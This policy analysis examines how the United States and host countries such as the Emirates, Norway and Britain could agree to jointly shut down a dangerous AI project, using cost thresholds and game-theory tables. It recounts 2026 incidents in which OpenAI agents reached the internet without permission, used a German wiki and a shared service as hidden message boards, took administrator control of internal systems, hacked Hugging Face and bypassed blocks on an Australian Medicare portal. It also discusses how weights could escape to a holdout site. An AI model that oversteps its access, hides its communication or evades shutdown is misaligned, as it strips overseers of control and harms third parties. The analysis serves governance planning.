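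That last result is weak evidence about frontier projects. Of the 30 systems, 15 were vehicles, eight were robots and only six were software agents. Perez hadn't planned this comparison in advance, and the classification of systems by autonomy is among the least reliable in the study. Two language models coded the incidents, and their codes for whether a stop had been feasible differed in about 40 percent of cases before Perez resolved the differences. The number of legal gaps is large partly because Perez counted deepfakes and similar content as legal problems, even though reliable screening for them doesn't exist.

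Even so, the July attack on Hugging Face fits the finding about agents, because OpenAI had the right to stop its own agents but took days to identify them. Besides addressing legal authority, H.R. 9917 and Sobel's amendment would require companies to have a working means of shutdown before an emergency.

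## How would governments agree that a system must be stopped?

In late 2026, most governments would have to rely largely on what others told them about the danger. The developer holds the evidence, its home government may see part of it, and a host such as Norway or the United Arab Emirates would probably get a summary and a few hours to decide. In two incidents that year, governments learned the facts days or months after the event. National institutes that test AI models could give an independent assessment, but they depend on access that developers grant voluntarily.

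### Why the evidence is hard to share

The best evidence about a dangerous system is in the developer's internal records: logs of what its agents did, the reasoning that models write out before acting, and test results for unreleased models. Few officials can interpret these records. Developers also have good reasons to keep them secret, because they reveal how a company builds its models and which security flaws the agents used. Governments can also impose secrecy. In August, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that the White House and AI companies were working on secret safety measures.

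Given a few weeks, an ally could send experts to check the developer's claims, but in an emergency it would have to act before checking them. Perez separates two issues that governments would need to settle: what evidence justifies a stop, and whose knowledge counts in deciding. The June order against Anthropic settled neither. American officials could enforce it without convincing anyone, but they would have to convince the host governments to carry out a coordinated shutdown.

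### Two kinds of error

A government can err by stopping a safe system or by failing to stop a dangerous one. Perez illustrates both errors with the stop button on an escalator. In February 2026, a man's shirt caught in an escalator near Boston and tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator, and he died ten days later. Pressing the button without cause can also injure people, because the escalator stops suddenly.

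Stopping a system is better than letting it run when the probability p that it is dangerous is greater than C / (C + L), where C is the loss from stopping a safe system and L is the loss that a shutdown would prevent if the system is dangerous. This is because stopping has an expected loss of (1 − p) × C, and not stopping has an expected loss of p × L.

Suppose Norway and the Emirates see the same evidence and agree on a 5 percent chance of disaster. The Emirates would lose more from a mistaken shutdown because they have more money and prestige invested in their site. The 5 percent figure is invented.

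| | Norway | United Arab Emirates |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of stopping a safe system (C) | $1 billion | $10 billion |
| Loss prevented by stopping a dangerous one (L) | $99 billion | $90 billion |
| Probability above which stopping is better | 1% | 10% |
| Expected cost of stopping, at 5% | $0.95 billion | $9.5 billion |
| Expected cost of not stopping, at 5% | $4.95 billion | $4.5 billion |

Norway would stop its site and the United Arab Emirates would not. More evidence might not help, because the two governments agree about what it shows. Compensating the Emirates for part of the cost of a mistaken shutdown would help more.

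Doubts about other hosts have a similar effect. If Norway thinks its own shutdown has only a one in ten chance of preventing the loss, because the Emirati site may keep running, the loss it can expect to prevent falls to $9.9 billion and its threshold rises to about 9 percent. At 5 percent, Norway would no longer stop either.

A short shutdown is easier to agree on. If a three-day stop cost the Emirates $0.5 billion, the chance of disaster that would justify it for them would fall to about 0.6 percent, as long as the governments could extend the stop before the danger returned. Governments could therefore accept weak evidence for the first few days and require much stronger evidence, checked by the host countries' own experts, for an extension. The civil court standard, that a claim is more likely true than not, would be far too demanding for the first step, because a government using it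 would leave a system running even if it thought the system had a 40 percent chance of causing a disaster.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The July attack by OpenAI's agents shows how slowly evidence can emerge even when the developer cooperates. Most dates in the table come from the technical report OpenAI published on August 26.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What governments knew, as far as is public |
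|---|---|---|
| May 26 | Agents in training reach the internet without permission; an internal team notices around this time | Nothing |
| June 27 | Staff trace a security alert to agents using a shared service as a message board, and let the test continue | Nothing |
| July 5 | Staff find that agents have taken administrator control of that service and shut it off; tests resume two days later | Nothing |
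| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face | Nothing |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack | An AI agent of unknown origin had attacked a company |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack | OpenAI's role, from about this date |
| July 21 | OpenAI publishes a first account | The outline of events |
| July 25 | OpenAI stops all training and inference of the main model involved | The outline of events |
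| August 26 | OpenAI and outside reviewers publish full reports | A detailed account |

Identifying the source took nine days from the start of the break-in, and a full account took 46 days. American law enforcement heard about the attack before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible. Hugging Face had reported it by July 16, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face called the FBI, according to *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. OpenAI told Reuters that the report contained inaccuracies but didn't specify them.

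Governments heard soon after OpenAI made the connection on July 20. European Commission officials said the company had informed them before it went public on July 21, according to The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, so the Commission must have heard within about a day. CNA's *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* reported that the US president's technology adviser had been briefed by July 23. Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks* cited a person familiar with the matter as saying that OpenAI had been in contact with the US government since learning of the breach.

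The main delay was inside OpenAI, before it understood what its own agents were doing. Metz and Stone reported in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that the company admitted some early signals could have led to a faster response. If OpenAI had been required to report any unintended internet access, officials might have heard about it in late May, more than six weeks before the attack.

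OpenAI and Hugging Face confirmed the link between OpenAI's agents and the credential theft at Hugging Face by comparing separate evidence. OpenAI found stolen credentials that its agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already detected the theft and replaced two of those credentials, and its investigation had found the address of an OpenAI server. A host government could use the same method if a system had attacked an organization in its country, because the developer would not control the victim's records. But a system that was improving itself too fast for anyone to oversee might leave no victim, in which case nearly all the evidence would come from the developer.

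A developer's assurance that it has stopped everything also needs checking. OpenAI recorded all work with the family of models behind the attack as shut down by July 23, but then found another version from the same family and shut it down on July 29.

### The Medicare portal

News of the second incident took far longer to reach the government concerned. On June 18, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got past blocks on an Australian government website that holds statistics from Medicare, the country's public health insurance. It read public and non-public files. OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of past agent runs and had recorded it by August 12.

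On September 10, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency in charge of the portal. The email went to an address for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. They read the message the next afternoon and confirmed the flaw on September 15. That evening they told Australia's signals intelligence agency and took the portal offline.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, based on documents a minister tabled in parliament, shows that news of the breach reached the prime minister's office and the national AI Safety Institute only on September 19. When a ministerial aide asked whether the agency had involved the institute, its security chief replied that his team had focused on verification and containment. KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) reports that the government wasn't confident it knew what the agent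 had done until OpenAI briefed officials on September 22.

| Stage | Days |
|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's record of it | Up to 55 |
| From that record to the email | At least 29 |
| From the email to the prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute | 9 |
| From there to OpenAI's technical briefing | 3 |
| **Total** | **96** |

The agent reached no patient records, as far as OpenAI could tell, and the deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor. Both OpenAI and the Australian agency would presumably move faster in an obvious emergency. But neither knew at first how serious the incident was, and an early warning of something worse could look just as harmless. Australia itself also lost nine days because the message went to people who weren't expecting it and didn't pass it to the government's AI specialists.

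OpenAI's new reporting policy may not make such incidents public much faster. According to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, the company puts incidents that affect a third party on a "Slow Track" for security reasons, though it intends to publish an initial notice as soon as possible.

### What developers must report

Few governments have a legal right to be told about incidents. As of July 2025, only China and the EU had adopted reporting requirements for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California has since added its own. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026), Arnold and Llerena argue that the Hugging Face case shows the need for better information-sharing rules.

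The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the Commission has been able to enforce that duty since August 2. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026) reported that, by September 1, the Commission had used its powers to send formal information requests to more than 30 AI companies.

The act's exemption for unreleased models may weaken this duty too. OpenAI never released the main model in the Hugging Face attack, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. But a Commission official said the act can apply if a model breaks out of a test and affects the EU market, according to a Euronews report cited in Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that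 the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. By mid-October, the EU's AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic while lawyers disputed the act's reach, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

Even a clear duty wouldn't help if the developer didn't notice the incident. Between May 11 and July 2, more than 3,000 agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used a German wiki as a message board and made over 14,000 edits. Outside researchers discovered this activity, which neither OpenAI nor the AI Office had noticed.

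### Choosing a trigger

The Hugging Face timeline also shows how much depends on the choice of trigger. Four possible triggers would have applied at very different times:

| Possible trigger | When the July case met it |
|---|---|
| Agents reach the internet without permission | May 26 |
| Agents take administrator control of the developer's own systems | June 26, though staff found out on July 5 |
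| Agents break into another organization | July 11, though nobody knew whose agents they were until July 20 |
| The developer can't stop the system | Never, as far as is public |

The first trigger would give the earliest warning but also the most false alarms. If it led straight to a shutdown, governments might have to stop several developers' projects every year. The last trigger would produce few false alarms, but by then the system might be impossible to stop.

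Governments could instead link each event to a different response. Unauthorized internet access could require a report to all the host governments. Loss of control over internal systems could require the developer to halt the model involved and admit inspectors. An attack on outsiders could justify a short coordinated shutdown unless the developer had already stopped the system. This would not cover rapid self-improvement, which has no such visible event. For that, governments would need someone they trusted to track an agreed measure, such as how much of its research a developer has handed over to its models.

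### The Boeing 737 MAX

In March 2019, aviation regulators had to decide whether to ground an airliner before they knew what was wrong with it. An Ethiopian Airlines Boeing 737 MAX crashed on March 10, killing 157 people. Another 737 MAX had crashed in Indonesia the previous October. Both planes were nearly new and crashed minutes after takeoff.

China grounded the plane on March 11, citing the similarity between the crashes. Britain and the EU did the same on March 12. The British regulator said it was acting as a precaution because it didn't have enough information from the flight recorder. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had certified the plane, also lacked that information but found "no basis" for a grounding that day. On March 13, Canada grounded the plane after studying satellite tracking data that suggested the two flights had followed similar paths. The United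 States followed within hours, citing the satellite data and evidence from the crash site.

The regulators disagreed more about how to act without the facts than about the facts themselves. Britain grounded the planes because data was missing, while the FAA let them keep flying for the same reason. The economic costs of grounding also differed, because the FAA was responsible for Boeing's home market. But cost doesn't fully explain the disagreement, since China grounded the planes even though its airlines had more of them than any other country's.

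The FAA, as the home regulator, also had evidence that the others lacked. After the Indonesian crash, it estimated internally that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix. The public learned of this only in December 2019, when a congressional committee released the estimate. Ethiopia sent the flight recorders to French investigators instead of American ones. In an AI emergency, countries hosting the data centers might similarly prefer that someone outside the developer's home country assess the danger.

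The grounding took about three and a half days to reach the United States. It worked even though the countries acted separately, because each country that grounded the plane protected the people in its own airspace, whatever others did. Stopping one country's share of an AI project gives that country much less protection if the system keeps running elsewhere.

### The Salisbury poisoning

Britain's response to the Salisbury poisoning shows how a government can persuade its allies with secret evidence. On March 4, 2018, Sergei Skripal, a former Russian officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter collapsed in the English city of Salisbury. On March 12, Prime Minister Theresa May told Parliament that the poison was a Russian-developed nerve agent and that Russia was "highly likely" to be responsible. Two days later she expelled 23 Russian diplomats.

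France at first asked for firmer proof, but on March 15 it accepted Britain's conclusion and joined Germany and the United States in a statement. Britain meanwhile gave allies unusually detailed intelligence, and on March 22 all EU leaders endorsed its assessment. On March 26, more than 20 countries announced expulsions together, and eventually 28 countries and NATO expelled over 150 Russians. The international chemical weapons watchdog did not confirm which poison was used until April 12, more than two weeks after most allies had acted.

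The allies could act before that confirmation partly because they had long shared intelligence with Britain. They also risked little, since a government can readmit diplomats. Even so, about a third of the other EU countries expelled nobody. Austria, for example, wanted to stay neutral and keep its channels to Moscow open. Those governments had accepted the same assessment but weighed the downsides differently, as the Emirates do in the numerical example.

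Shared intelligence can also be wrong. In February 2003, the United States presented the UN Security Council with secret evidence of Iraqi weapons programs that turned out not to exist. A host country that remembered this could reasonably ask for more than an American summary, especially if a shutdown would help the AI company's American rivals. Britain also had three weeks to build its case, while governments considering an AI shutdown might have less than a day.

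### Whose judgment would other governments trust?

The developer has the most information about its system. If it says the system is dangerous, governments should usually believe it, because the admission goes against its own interests. They should give much less weight to its assurance that a system is safe. OpenAI was preparing for a possible stock market listing in July, and on June 27 its own staff had decided that the test could continue. According to the Reuters report, it also runs so many tests at once that employees sometimes struggle to keep up with the data.

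National AI institutes are more independent. The British AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation test leading models, often before release. The American agreements with developers are voluntary. They began with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and had extended to Microsoft, Google and xAI by May 2026, according to Perez. An institute can test what a model is capable of, but it doesn't monitor what thousands of agents are doing inside the company at any given time. Testing before release could also miss a model the developer never plans to release, such as the main model in the Hugging Face attack.

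The American institute belongs to the Commerce Department, which issued the June order against Anthropic, so a host country might not see it as neutral. The Straits Times' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident* describes Senator Mark Warner's proposal to have the National Security Agency test the most powerful models before release. That could help the American government understand the models, but an intelligence agency's findings might be harder to share. Other governments would probably give more weight to a British finding, particularly if British experts had run their own tests.

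The institutes also have an international network, founded in November 2024 by Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network helps the institutes compare testing methods, but it doesn't give every member access to every model. Neither Norway nor the Emirates was a founder.

Evaluators embedded in the laboratories could monitor systems between occasional tests. If the developers gave them access, they could examine internal models and read logs as events happened. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed such evaluators in September, and OpenAI committed itself to a similar arrangement. But these are company promises, and an evaluator who can report only to the company, or only to Washington, would be of little use to a Norwegian minister.

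The review of the Hugging Face attack shows how a developer can limit what outside reviewers examine. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two groups that study risky AI behavior, to analyze only July 7 to 13. That period excluded the warnings in May and June and most of OpenAI's response. Perez proposes giving regulators and independent evaluators an enforceable right to the evidence on which a decision to stop a system must be based.

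Existing international panels have the least access to information about a system, though they might look the most neutral. The UN created a 40-member scientific panel on AI in 2025. Its members, like the experts behind the *International AI Safety Report*, spend months assessing mainly published research and can't demand a developer's logs.

For the hypothetical project, British experts are probably the best starting point, because Britain is one of the hosts and its institute has tested American models. If embedded evaluators could alert that institute and its American counterpart at the same time, each could examine the logs and report separately. The Norwegian and Emirati governments would still rely on foreigners, but no longer only on the developer and its home state.

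## Would Gulf and European hosts join a US-led shutdown?

Most hosts would probably agree to switch off their part of a project for a few days if the United States had already stopped its own sites and asked them to follow. It would be much harder to get their agreement to a shutdown lasting months, especially from the United Arab Emirates, the largest foreign host in the hypothetical example. This is a judgment based on what each government stands to gain and lose. None appears to have said publicly how it would respond.

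| Host | Closest public statement by officials | Likely answer (inferred) |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | The ambassador in Washington says his country is "all in on American tech" | Yes to a few days; to months only with compensation or under pressure |
| Saudi Arabia | None known | Similar to the Emirates |
| United Kingdom | The government rejected a shutdown power of its own in September | Yes, if British experts agree about the danger |
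| France | President Macron welcomed American concern about frontier models but criticized the June order | Yes, if Washington consults Paris first and shares the evidence |
| Norway | None known | Yes, if Britain or another close ally joins |
| EU institutions | The Commission wants Europe to depend less on foreign technology | Could endorse a shutdown but not carry one out |

### American leverage over the Emirates

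The Emirates' strongest reason to join is that they need American chips. The Biden administration limited how many they could buy because of their ties to China. In May 2025 the two governments agreed on a framework for AI cooperation. According to the White House, as quoted in KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*, the Emirates would align their national security rules with American ones, prevent the diversion of American technology, and pay for data centers in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the Emirates. A draft allowed the Emirates 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, 100,000 of them for G42, according to unnamed sources cited by Malay Mail (2025). Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE* reported that the first licenses for Nvidia's chips went to American companies operating in the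 country and none to G42.

The Commerce Department eased these limits in July 2026, but only for approved buyers. Under the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), advanced chips still need a license unless they go to an Emirati government agency, to G42 or its cloud company Core42, or to one of eight American companies. Those eight include OpenAI but not Anthropic. State-owned companies don't count as government agencies.

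The approval for G42 and Core42 expires on April 6, 2027, unless the department renews it or the companies "become U.S. companies". Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) points out that the rule doesn't define that phrase. American export control experts told EnterpriseAM (*Will G42 become a US company?*, 2026) that they had never seen such a condition and didn't know whether to take it seriously.

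The expiry date makes a threat against G42 fairly credible, because Washington could end the company's license-free access by doing nothing. A threat against the whole country is less credible, because carrying it out would also hurt the eight American companies, and the United States has military bases in the Emirates and a pledge of $1.4 trillion in Emirati investment. Business ties to the president's family also complicate the threat. The state-backed investment firm MGX used a digital currency issued by a Trump-affiliated company for a $2 billion investment, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). In the July rule, Washington promises to "favorably review" chip applications involving MGX. An Emirati leader could reasonably doubt that this White House would impose a lasting chip ban over a refusal.

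The Emirates also depend on American protection. Iran fired more than 2,800 drones and missiles at them during the 2026 war, more than it fired at Israel, according to *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, a Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times. In July the Emirates and the United States set up a joint military task force on AI in Abu Dhabi. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* quotes the ambassador, Yousef Al Otaiba, as saying "We are not hedging" about his country's commitment to American technology. He was talking about buying the technology and didn't mention shutting it down.

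As part of the partnership, G42 is piloting a system meant to give American officials a live view of what is running on American chips in the Emirates. If it works as described, they could check that a G42 site had shut down without having to send inspectors. But the system is voluntary, so G42 could presumably withdraw it in a dispute. The US Department of Commerce's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*, the published summary of the 2025 agreement, contains nothing about shutting down a data center. The agreement did create a working group, which has since met in Washington and could negotiate shutdown terms.

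Finally, the Emirates would face the same danger as everyone else. A system attacking banks and power grids could reach Abu Dhabi from Texas, so the location of the machines would not protect the country.

### Why the Emirates might refuse

The sites are expensive. The Emirati AI minister, Omar Al Olama, said in January 2026 that the 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi would cost more than $30 billion (Cabral, *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says*). That figure probably excludes most of the chips, since the Wall Street Journal report puts the cost of one gigawatt, with servers, at $50 billion or more. At that rate, the hypothetical project's 200 MW Emirati site would be worth about $10 billion.

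A short stop would put little of this money at risk. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100 MW data center with recent Nvidia chips earns nearly $200 million a month. A 200 MW site would lose about $13 million a day, or $40 million in three days and $2.4 billion in six months. The damage to the country's reputation might be greater, if developers decided to build in places less willing to switch data centers off.

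The war has made that reputation more fragile. Amazon's damaged data centers in the Gulf were still mostly offline in September, and OpenAI hadn't signed a lease at the Abu Dhabi campus. If OpenAI still has no machines there, the Emirates have none to shut down at that site. Other construction has continued. EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) reports more than $100 billion of major projects across the Gulf, with no broad work stoppages.

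The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) reported that Emirati officials are also revising the plan for the campus in response to the attacks. One option is to spread the data centers across the country, which would protect them better against drones but give officials more buildings to enter in a shutdown.

Iran has threatened governments that give money, land or energy to AI companies it accuses of aiding its enemies. Emirati leaders might worry that a sudden closure would look like giving in to Iran. But the threats also make American protection more valuable to them.

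Emirati funds also own shares in the developers. MGX has stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Semafor, and it helped lead OpenAI's funding round of more than $120 billion in March 2026. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the national security adviser, chairs both MGX and G42, so the person most likely to advise the president on a shutdown would lead both the company building the site and an investor in the developer. Other Gulf states have smaller conflicts of interest. Qatar's sovereign fund has invested in Anthropic and xAI, and the Saudi company Humain put $3 billion into xAI, a stake that later became SpaceX shares, according to Fortune (2026).

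These shareholdings are a weaker reason to refuse than they appear. The developer's value would already have fallen once the American sites stopped, and one working site in Abu Dhabi would do little to restore it. MGX also owns part of the developer's rivals, which might gain customers.

The state's growing use of American models is a better reason. On November 2, Abu Dhabi organizations signed four agreements with OpenAI, according to The National's *Adnoc signs agreement with OpenAI and G42 to deploy Frontier AI* (2026):

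- ADNOC, the state oil company, will use OpenAI's agents in its operations.
- The Abu Dhabi government is converting policies and regulations into a form that AI systems can read, starting with food imports.
- Mubadala, a sovereign wealth fund, will use OpenAI's models to analyze investments.
- The G42 subsidiary Inception42 signed a five-year agreement to spread the technology through government, business and education.

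ADNOC plans to have OpenAI's agents draw up development plans for oil fields and continuously estimate the value of oil still in the ground. More than 40,000 of its employees already have ChatGPT, according to Gulf News' *ADNOC tasks OpenAI agents with valuing every oil barrel*. Losing the models today would slow planning but probably wouldn't stop oil production, because the agreements are new, people still oversee the important decisions and ADNOC has its own AI system. The loss could be much more serious in a few years.

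ADNOC's new system will run on machines in the Emirates. A local site might keep ADNOC's service going after every American site had stopped, if it had staff who could run the models without the developer's help. This gives the Emirati government a reason to refuse that a country served from abroad doesn't have.

Emirati leaders could also suspect that the emergency was a pretext, for instance to force G42 into American ownership. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) argues that Washington treated investment in Gulf data centers as a "loyalty test" and then used the centers for its military. Abu Dhabi also has an older grievance, because foreign regulators closed the bank BCCI in 1991 when Abu Dhabi was its main owner.

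China, the obvious alternative supplier, would have few chips to spare if the Emirates lost access to American ones. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that China made only 1 to 4 percent as many AI chips as the United States in 2025. Breaking with Washington would therefore leave the Emirates with too few new chips to fill their expensive data centers.

### Europe's reaction to the June order

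European governments would lose less money than the Emirates because they host little frontier compute. Their main reason to refuse would be distrust. The June order to Anthropic cut European users off from two models overnight, and politicians in several countries concluded that Washington could switch off technology they relied on. Al Carns, a British member of Parliament, complained that hospitals, companies and researchers had lost access, according to *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026). Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, said that Europe had always known about its dependence but "never really felt" it before.

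Nobody asked the Europeans about the June order, but Washington would need them to act in a coordinated shutdown, and each host could refuse. That difference matters to these critics. The request would also be more believable if the United States had already halted 1,600 MW of the project on its own territory, because most of the cost would then fall on an American company. Washington could still be favoring that company's rivals, however.

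Refusing to join the shutdown would not necessarily protect a host country's public services. If the developer obeyed the American order, a British hospital that used the model would lose it whether or not Britain joined. Refusing would help the hospital only if someone could keep the British site running without the developer.

### Britain and the Data Centre Covenant

Britain has strong reasons to join. It is a close American ally and has its own experts to check the evidence. Its government has objected to a domestic shutdown power on the grounds that a system blocked in Britain would keep running elsewhere, but this objection would largely disappear if the American sites had already stopped and the other hosts were joining.

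The government also wants many more data centers, so it could be reluctant to close one. It estimates that Britain will need 6 GW of AI data center capacity by 2030, about three times the capacity of all its data centers today. The hypothetical project's 100 MW would be about 5 percent of today's total.

To attract this investment, ministers published the Data Centre Covenant on October 28. Legal 500's *Power For A Promise* (2026) describes it as a bargain in which "strategic" data centers get help with grid connections if they meet five tests covering energy costs, local communities, the environment, jobs and security. The security test includes sharing information with the government and providing secure computing for public services such as the National Health Service.

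None of the five tests requires a data center to be able to shut down an AI system on request. Information-sharing could help officials find the right machines, but some of the Covenant's other aims would make a shutdown harder. Health service computers might share a building with the AI project, and the most important sites may get temporary power plants, which would keep them running if grid power were cut.

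The Covenant is policy rather than law, and the government hasn't settled what "strategic" means, so it could still add a tested means of shutdown to the conditions. Companies facing years of waiting for a grid connection would have a strong reason to accept.

### France, Norway and the EU institutions

France's position after the June order was mixed. President Emmanuel Macron called it a "good thing" that American officials recognized the danger of frontier models but described the order as "strictly nationalist", according to Capacity's *Tech titans caution G7* (2026). Former prime minister Édouard Philippe warned that others can unplug infrastructure they control. These statements suggest that France would object more to taking American instructions than to stopping a dangerous system. It might also want a formal role in deciding when the machines could restart. France would lose less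 than most European countries if an American developer went offline, because it has Mistral, Europe's best-known AI company, though Mistral's models are behind the American ones.

Norwegian officials don't seem to have said whether they would join a US-led shutdown. Norway belongs to NATO and would probably want to avoid being the only ally to refuse. It also has a small financial stake in any one project. According to Capacity, Microsoft has taken over the Stargate Norway data center from OpenAI, so the projects with machines in Norway may keep changing. The government's main difficulty would be judging the evidence for a shutdown.

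The European Commission can't send anyone into a data center, but its opinion could influence the governments that can. Opposing a shutdown would be awkward for the Commission after it championed the world's best-known AI safety law. Its plans for technological independence could lead it either way. On June 3, just before the order to Anthropic, it proposed laws that aim to triple the EU's data center capacity within five to seven years. Officials could argue that halting a site at Washington's request undermines this effort, or that a country which can switch off machines on its own soil has gained some independence.

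Phillips-Robins and colleagues support the second argument, writing that even a single-digit percentage of the world's compute could give a country influence if it can credibly take that compute offline. But Europe will depend on American suppliers for years in any case. Under the Commission's proposal, about 90 percent of public cloud contracts would remain open to all suppliers.

### A choice between two hosts

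Doubts about other hosts do the most harm when they are mutual. Suppose the American and British sites have stopped, while the Emirati and Norwegian sites are still running. The Emirati and Norwegian governments both see a 5 percent chance of a disaster that would cost each of them $100 billion, and only stopping both sites would prevent it. Stopping both is worth $5 billion to each government on average. A six-month shutdown would cost the Emirates $3 billion and Norway $1 billion. The probability and size of the disaster are invented, but the shutdown costs are close to six months of lost revenue at the rate given earlier.

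The table shows what each government gains or loses, in billions of dollars, compared with both sites continuing.

| | Norway joins | Norway refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Emirates join** | Emirates +2, Norway +4 | Emirates −3, Norway 0 |
| **Emirates refuse** | Emirates 0, Norway −1 | Emirates 0, Norway 0 |

Norway and the Emirates each do better by joining if they expect the other to join, and by refusing if they expect the other to refuse, though both refusing leaves them worse off than a joint shutdown. If q is the probability that Norway joins, the Emirates gain 5q − 3 on average by joining, so they should join only if q is above 60 percent. Norway should join if the Emirates are more than 20 percent likely to join.

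For a three-day shutdown that the governments could extend, which would cost the Emirates about $0.04 billion, their threshold falls below 1 percent.

The United States could change the Emirates' choice about the six-month shutdown in several ways:

| American offer or threat | How sure the Emirates must be that Norway will join |
|---|---|
| None | More than 60% |
| Pay the Emirates $2 billion if they join | More than 20% |
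| Pay them $3 billion, but only if they join and Norway refuses | Any chance above zero |
| Threaten a chip cutoff that would cost them $20 billion, with a 10% chance of carrying it out | More than 20% |
| The same threat, with more than a 15% chance of carrying it out | They join whatever Norway does |

The guarantee against being the only one to stop is the cheapest of these measures, because the United States pays nothing if both join. But the Emirates would have to believe that Washington would pay, and Congress might have to approve the money. The United States also loses nothing if the threat works, and the threat doesn't have to be very credible, because losing access to chips would hurt the Emirates far more than a six-month shutdown.

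But a threat could also make the Emirates doubt the emergency. If it convinced their leaders that Washington had commercial motives, they might lower their estimate of the danger from, say, 5 percent to 2 percent. With a 10 percent chance that the cutoff would follow, they would need to be more than 50 percent sure that Norway would join, which is not much lower than the 60 percent they needed without a threat.

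The calculation also assumes that a host gains nothing by continuing while the other stops. If the Emirates could earn more than $2 billion by taking over work from the Norwegian site, they would do better to refuse even if Norway were certain to join. Compensation or a credible cutoff could still outweigh that gain, as could a guarantee that no site would take over work from stopped sites and that all sites would restart on the same day.

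## What if one host acts late or refuses?

One host's refusal would usually weaken a coordinated shutdown without defeating it. If the United Arab Emirates kept 200 MW of the hypothetical project running while the other 1,800 MW stopped, the project would lose nine tenths of its compute, and a large training run could take years instead of months. But the remaining machines could still run a finished model at full capability, though in fewer copies. Even a delay of less than an hour could leave enough time to send the model's weights to another country.

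### What 200 MW can still do

Suppose the project was about to start a training run that needed three months on all 2,000 MW. The Emirati site has a tenth of the compute, so the same run would take 30 months there at equal efficiency. But if a run had only nine days of work left, the site could finish it in 90 days.

The 30-month figure also assumes that the site never gets better chips or methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of capability to a third of the previous year's amount each year. Stopping one project wouldn't stop other developers' research, and the Emirati site could use whatever they published. Chips might also keep arriving. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), which models AI pauses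 between rival powers, assumes that compute doubles every six months. The table applies both rates to the Emirati site.

| What changes at the site | Time to finish the three-month run |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 months |
| Methods improve threefold each year | 14 months |
| Compute doubles every six months | 13 months |
| Both | Between 9 and 10 months |

The last three figures favor the holdout because they assume it can apply each improvement to a run already under way. If it had to start again to use a better method, its best plan without new chips would be to wait 11 months and finish after 22 months in total. Still, the other governments couldn't count on having 30 months, and cutting off new chips would gain them at least several months.

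Research may slow down less than training. In Gan's model, quadrupling the compute used for research only doubles the speed of progress. This is an assumption rather than a measurement, but if it is right, a site with a tenth of the compute could continue research at almost a third of the original speed. If the system is improving itself, 200 MW might therefore be enough to continue the process that alarmed governments.

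Inference needs far fewer machines. At the density of the Norwegian data center described earlier, 200 MW would power roughly 95,000 advanced chips. If one copy of the model needs eight chips, the Emirati site could run about 12,000 copies, each of which could support several agents. The July attack on Hugging Face involved about 700 agents.

How much the remaining site matters therefore depends on the danger:

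| Danger | Importance of the remaining 200 MW |
|---|---|
| A model that nobody has trained yet | Low for the first months |
| A training run that is almost finished | High within weeks |
| A finished model that is attacking other computers | High at once, unless someone cuts the site's network links |
| A model that is improving itself | High, though progress would be slower |
| Copies of the model already running elsewhere | Lower, because stopping the site wouldn't stop those copies |

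### The cost of delay

If the danger is urgent, a host that acts late can do as much damage as one that refuses. Suppose the American, Emirati, Norwegian and British governments each take two days on average to act, and their delays are independent and exponentially distributed. A government that has already waited a day will then still take two more days on average.

On average, the first of the four governments acts after half a day, the second two thirds of a day later, the third a day after that, and the last after another two days. The last therefore acts after about 4.2 days on average, more than twice the average for a single government. The chance that all four act within 24 hours is only 2 percent, and the chance that the last takes more than a week is 11 or 12 percent. For the last government to act within 12 hours on average, each would need to average less than six hours.

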